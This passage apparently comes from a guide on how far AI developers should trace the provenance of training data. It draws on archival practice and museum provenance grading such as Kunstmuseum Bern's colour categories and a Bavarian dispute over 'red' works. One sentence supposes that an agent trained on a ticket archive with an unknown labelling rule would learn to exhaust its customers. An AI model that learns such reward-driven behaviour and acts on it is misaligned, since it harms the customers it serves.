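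Archivists don't trace everything equally. The Society of American Archivists' *5.1 Custodial History (Added Value)* treats even the chain of previous holders as optional. The effort spent tracing training data should depend mainly on how directly the records shape a model's behavior.

| Use of the records | How far to trace |
|---|---|
| A small part of the pretraining text | Fill in what the contract and files show, and mark the rest "not sought" |
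| Demonstrations, or tasks in a simulated workplace | Also look for incentives, deletion rules and model-written text, and run break tests |
| Labels or rewards | Look for an answer in every field, interview former staff, and check a sample by hand on both sides of every break |

An archive that makes up a large share of the training at any stage should move down a row. A label whose rule is still unknown at the end shouldn't be used as a reward unless the hand-checked sample supports it.

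Within each row, the developer can stop when no likely answer would change what it does with the data. More formally, a further search is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the search changes the decision, *L* is the loss it would then prevent and *C* is its cost. If interviews with three former employees cost $3,000 and have a one in ten chance of saving a $500,000 training run, they are worth $50,000. These figures are guesses, but the interviews would still be worthwhile if the benefit were a tenth of that. If the tickets were only a tiny part of a pretraining mixture, *p* would be close to zero and the developer could skip them. Interviews should usually come first, because people forget and move away while the files stay as they are.

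A gap is also less urgent when nothing about it is suspicious. Most of the works that Kunstmuseum Bern inherited had incomplete histories for 1933 to 1945, and the museum split them into two groups. Its *Provenance categories* (2021) uses "yellow-green" for gaps without signs of looting and "yellow-red" for gaps with signs of looting or conspicuous circumstances. After further research, the first group had 1,091 works and the second had 29 (Kunstmuseum Bern, 2021).

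Kunstmuseum Bern's *The Gurlitt Estate* explains how the museum used these grades to decide what to do with each work. It kept the yellow-green works. It gave up yellow-red works to the German state if more research couldn't substantiate the suspicion. Where the suspicion had grown stronger, it kept investigating to reach a fair solution with possible claimants. A developer could similarly accept and note an ordinary gap in a ticket archive, but hold back any labels that change suddenly at the edge of a gap.

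This only works if someone can find the gaps again. The Info-Muse Network's *Documenting Missing and Uncertain Information* (2004), a guide for museums in Quebec, gives staff fixed ways to mark missing and uncertain details so that they can search for them later and decide what to research next. A developer could use the five grades to list every dataset that supplies rewards and is still marked "not sought" under labelling instructions.

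The other objection is that grades make guesswork look exact. They can mislead people who see them without the notes. In February 2025 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Bavaria's state art collections held 200 looted works, all marked "red", according to the collections' own internal records. The Bavarian State Painting Collections (2025) replied that only 97 works were red. The colour could mean that a first check had raised a suspicion, or that someone had made a claim to the work, even if the claim had already failed. Staff had used the colours to decide which of more than 5,000 works to research in depth. The newspaper later clarified its online article, though each side stood by its account.

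The collections had used one colour for two different facts, and outsiders read it as an overall judgement. A developer would make the same mistake by combining the nine fields into a provenance score. A ticket archive with eight well-documented fields and an unknown labelling rule would score high, yet an agent trained on it would still learn to exhaust its customers. It is safer to keep each grade next to its statement, with a date and a note, and to give errors as ranges.

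The grades also depend on honest sources. A seller has a reason to say that nothing is missing, and a developer in a hurry may be happy to believe it. For labels and rewards, such an assertion should be treated as a claim to check. The easiest time to ask for better evidence is before the sale, when the founder still knows where the staff manual and software settings are and the buyer can make them part of the purchase.
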